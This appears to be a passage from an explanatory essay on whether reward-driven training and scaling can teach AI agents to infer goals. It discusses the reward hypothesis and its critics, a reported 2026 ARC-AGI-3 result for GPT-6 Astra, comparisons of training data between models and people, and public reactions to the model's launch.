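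Whether a system that needs every goal spelled out could be generally intelligent therefore depends partly on how we define the term. In practice, such a system would be much less useful than a person, because people leave most of what they want unsaid. A colleague who needed a numerical score for every task would hardly count as able to do the job.

### Can rewards teach an agent to find goals?

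Somebody has already chosen the goal of training as a whole, but a single reward can cover many tasks with different goals. Suppose a robot trains in a million rooms. In each one, a person wants either a cup or a book, and the robot earns 1 point for bringing the right object. Each step the person takes has an 80% chance of being towards the object they want. A robot that ignores the person will be right half the time. One that goes by the person's first step will be right 80% of the time, and one that goes by the majority of the first three steps will be right about 90% of the time.

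Robots that get better at inferring goals receive more reward, even though the reward does not measure goal inference directly. Somebody has to know the goal of each person in the training rooms, but not the goals of people the robot meets after training. AssistanceZero, which helps build houses in Minecraft, learned in this way and could then help with a house whose blueprint it had not seen.

People also start with motives they did not choose, such as hunger and fear of pain, so being given a goal does not by itself prevent a learner from becoming intelligent. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) stress in *Scalar reward is not enough* that people and animals have to balance many such motives, none of which is the single goal of reproducing. They still accept that maximising a single reward could be enough to produce knowledge, learning and imitation.

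Vamplew and colleagues mainly object to representing everything an agent wants with one number. Suppose a robot can tidy a room quickly but carelessly, scoring 10 for speed and 0 for care, or slowly and carefully, scoring 0 for speed and 10 for care. It can also compromise and score 4 on each. If the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, the compromise is always worth 4 and the better extreme is always worth at least 5, so the robot will never compromise. A formula that takes the lower of the two scores would favour the compromise, so this example is an objection only to weighted averages. But Vamplew and colleagues add that some priorities, such as an absolute rule that safety comes before speed, cannot be expressed as one number.

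Their point about new tasks is more directly relevant to goal inference. An agent that has only observed its current reward has no basis for changing its behaviour if the reward changes greatly. An agent that keeps separate totals for speed and care could switch almost immediately when given new weights, but someone would still have to provide those weights or the agent would have to infer them.

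Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, goes further and argues that reward maximisation does not explain knowledge, generalisation or imitation. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, because it is repeatedly asserted without specific evidence. For example, if an agent fails to learn goal inference, a defender can always reply that the environment was not rich enough to require it. The hypothesis becomes testable only when someone specifies an environment and an amount of experience.

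Learning to infer a goal is also different from adopting it. The pebble collector might know exactly what a quarry worker wants and help only if that brings in more pebbles. Silver and Sutton suggest a way to connect the two. A neural network would turn an agent's interactions with a user and the environment into a reward. If the user said "improve my fitness", the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction would then help correct the reward.

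This moves goal inference into the network that produces the reward, but the same ambiguity arises there. Suppose a user walks more and sleeps better in the same month, and reports being satisfied. A reward for walking and a reward for sleeping both fit this feedback. An agent with the first reward might suggest a long walk at midnight. The user's complaint would then help correct the reward, so the method could work where mistakes do little harm and people notice them. Silver and Sutton only sketch the method and report no experiment.

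### Did scaling produce the 2026 results?

The evidence counts most strongly against the claim that scaling cannot improve goal-finding. In spring 2026, the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and by September GPT-6 Astra had almost reached the maximum score. ARC Prize says that Astra has met the organization's standard for achieving goals without specific instructions. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are a limited kind of environment, but the result contradicts critics who say that large trained systems cannot find goals at all.

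The cause of the improvement is much harder to identify. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports, including her own publication's, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Astra had memory features in that test. Under the same standard conditions, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. That is still an eightfold increase without the memory features, so the model itself must also have improved.

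More computing power may have contributed. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, Nvidia's chief executive said that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 units of his company's Grace Blackwell hardware. Nvidia profits from the belief that more hardware produces better AI, and the figure doesn't show how much more computing power Astra needed than Sol. OpenAI could also have changed the training data, the reinforcement learning and the way the model reasons before acting. Outsiders can't separate the effects of these factors without versions of Astra that differ in only one of them.

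The evidence therefore affects the three versions of the claim differently. The view that pretraining alone is enough has the least support, since models that answered without reasoning first still did poorly on the much older ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The case for learning from experience looks stronger, because developers commonly use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. But Astra did not learn mainly from its own experience in the way Silver and Sutton propose, since OpenAI also trains its models on huge amounts of human text. The evidence affects "Reward is enough" the least, because nobody has tried to produce a system like Astra from a single reward in a single environment.

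Games also suit current training methods. ARC Prize Foundation says that reasoning models do well when their earlier training covers the subject and a program can check exactly whether an answer is right. A program can check whether a player has met a game's fixed win condition, but no program can reliably check whether a living room is "nicer", and the user who asked for that may not know what they want until they see it. If ARC Prize Foundation is right, more reinforcement learning might keep improving agents at games while helping much less with goals like the user's.

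### How much earlier training is too much?

Even if scaled training can produce an agent that works out the goal of a task, critics may object that it took far too much training. How that amount compares with what a person needs depends on what counts as training.

| | EfficientZero learning an Atari game | Astra in a new ARC-AGI-3 game | An adult in a new ARC-AGI-3 game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier practice on the same game | None | Probably none | None |
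| Practice on similar games | None | Unknown | Varies from person to person |
| Other earlier experience | None | Vast amounts of text and other data | A lifetime |
| Practice needed to play well | About two hours | Usually fewer actions than people | A few minutes to about 20 minutes, if successful |
| Has to work out the goal | No | Yes | Yes |

EfficientZero comes closest to learning from scratch, but it is the only one of the three that is given the score. CompressARC, the small network that trains on one ARC puzzle at a time, has to work out a rule, but it solved only a fifth of its puzzles. So a system can infer some rules with very little data, but no system has come close to Astra's results that way.

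ARC Prize counts only the actions an agent takes in the new game. This is practical because nobody can list everything a person has learned, and companies rarely publish all their training data. The foundation compares the models it tests to a person who walks into its testing centre for the first time. By this measure, Astra learns new games at least as efficiently as people do.

Counting all earlier experience is much harder, and the answer depends on the unit. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day will have met about 200 million words by the age of 18. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which is over a thousand times as much, and newer models have generally had much more. But if the person is awake for 16 hours a day and their eyes deliver a megabyte per second, they will have received almost 400 terabytes by the same age. That is about 300 times as much data as GPT-3's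 training text, which comes to about 1.2 terabytes.

Neither ratio is conclusive. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, because a room looks almost the same from one second to the next. But a child can choose what to look at, and can knock over a cup to see what happens, which makes the data more informative than the same amount of video. A child also watches people pursue goals all day, whereas a language model mostly learns about this from text.

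Evolution further complicates the comparison. Silver and colleagues give the example of a newborn gazelle that has to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. They accept that such knowledge cannot come from the animal's own experience, and attribute it to evolution in animals and to design in machines. Measured by storage size, people inherit very little. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds less than a gigabyte, while GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up about 350 gigabytes in a common format.

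However, even a short piece of inherited knowledge can be extremely useful. The expectation that people want objects rather than places might take few bits to store, but it can settle a question that a thousand demonstrations could not. Evolution also tested such expectations over an enormous number of lives. If that process counts as training, people have had far more training than any model. If only the resulting knowledge counts, we could reasonably make the same allowance for whatever a model's designers built in.

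The fairest way to count training depends on the purpose of the comparison. For predicting whether an agent will cope with an unfamiliar job, only the amount it needs to learn on that job matters, provided the job really is unfamiliar. For explaining how people learn, the total matters, because a learning process that needs a thousand times as many words as a child receives cannot fully explain how children learn language. Critics who say that a system should find goals "without extensive training" often don't specify whether they mean training on the new job or all training.

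ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses in one attempt at a game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, roughly 500,000 times as much. But the $340 is a company's price, which also has to cover hardware and staff, so the difference in energy must be smaller.

### Reactions to Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing on 3 September 2026 by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that he also said people might look back and conclude that AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model. Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* recounts that when reporters pressed him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left it to others to decide whether Astra qualified, though he personally thought it did. OpenAI's launch page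 did not claim that Astra was AGI.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Performance on a puzzle game cannot show that a system meets this definition. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks, and concludes that the question remains open.

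The results OpenAI did report for work on computers were mixed. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks in real software, Astra scored 59.3% and Sol 53.6%. On AutomationBench, Astra scored 41.4% and Sol 18.1%. These gains are much smaller than the rise on ARC-AGI-3. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gains are not directly comparable, but these results don't suggest that professional work improved as much as finding goals in games did.

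ARC Prize defines AGI differently, as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Its president, Greg Kamradt, said in OpenAI's announcement that Astra was the best model the foundation had tested and a "meaningful step change". In its own statement, the foundation calls the result progress towards generalisation but says, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its reason, as in March, is that a system could master these games without being generally intelligent.

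François Chollet and his co-founder, Mike Knoop, reviewed that statement before ARC Prize published it. Chollet has long doubted that language models lead to AGI. He said on a podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, a remark Afifi-Sabet repeats in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. But after the launch of ARC-AGI-3, he said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By that standard, the models he doubted have made real progress, though he may reasonably ask how much of it came from methods added to them since.

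The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another long-standing critic of language models, responded on launch day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the model impressive but said the key question was how robust its new abilities are. He expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also felt vindicated, because he had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and Astra wrote compact symbolic notes about each game.

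Supporters of scaled learning could cite the same notes. EMPA, the earlier game-playing program, had a built-in language for describing games, whereas ARC Prize reports that Astra developed its own notation as it played. If OpenAI did not specifically train Astra to do this, Marcus was right about what an agent needs but wrong if he thought people would have to build it in. OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's training to show whether it did.

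Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. According to Diario TI, Marcus replied that Huang had given neither a definition nor enough evidence. Marcus estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had written with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Those criteria are their own proposal, so failing them does not disprove Huang's claim, but they specify in advance what would count as AGI.

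Other critics objected to the harness. Live Science describes researchers' concern that Astra's top score relied on "heavy prompt optimization" and on software that rival developers could not use. The first criticism does not match ARC Prize's account, since the memory features contain no advice about the games. The second is a fair objection to ranking companies by their best scores, but a weaker objection to the claim that Astra can find goals, because Astra scored 62.7% with the same software that every other model used.

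ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. In July, Alberto asked how many more versions of the benchmark anyone could design. The foundation calls the gap between AI and human intelligence a moving target, so a high score on one version leads to a new version. But its definition implies that the series would have to stop when its designers could no longer find anything that people learn more efficiently than machines.
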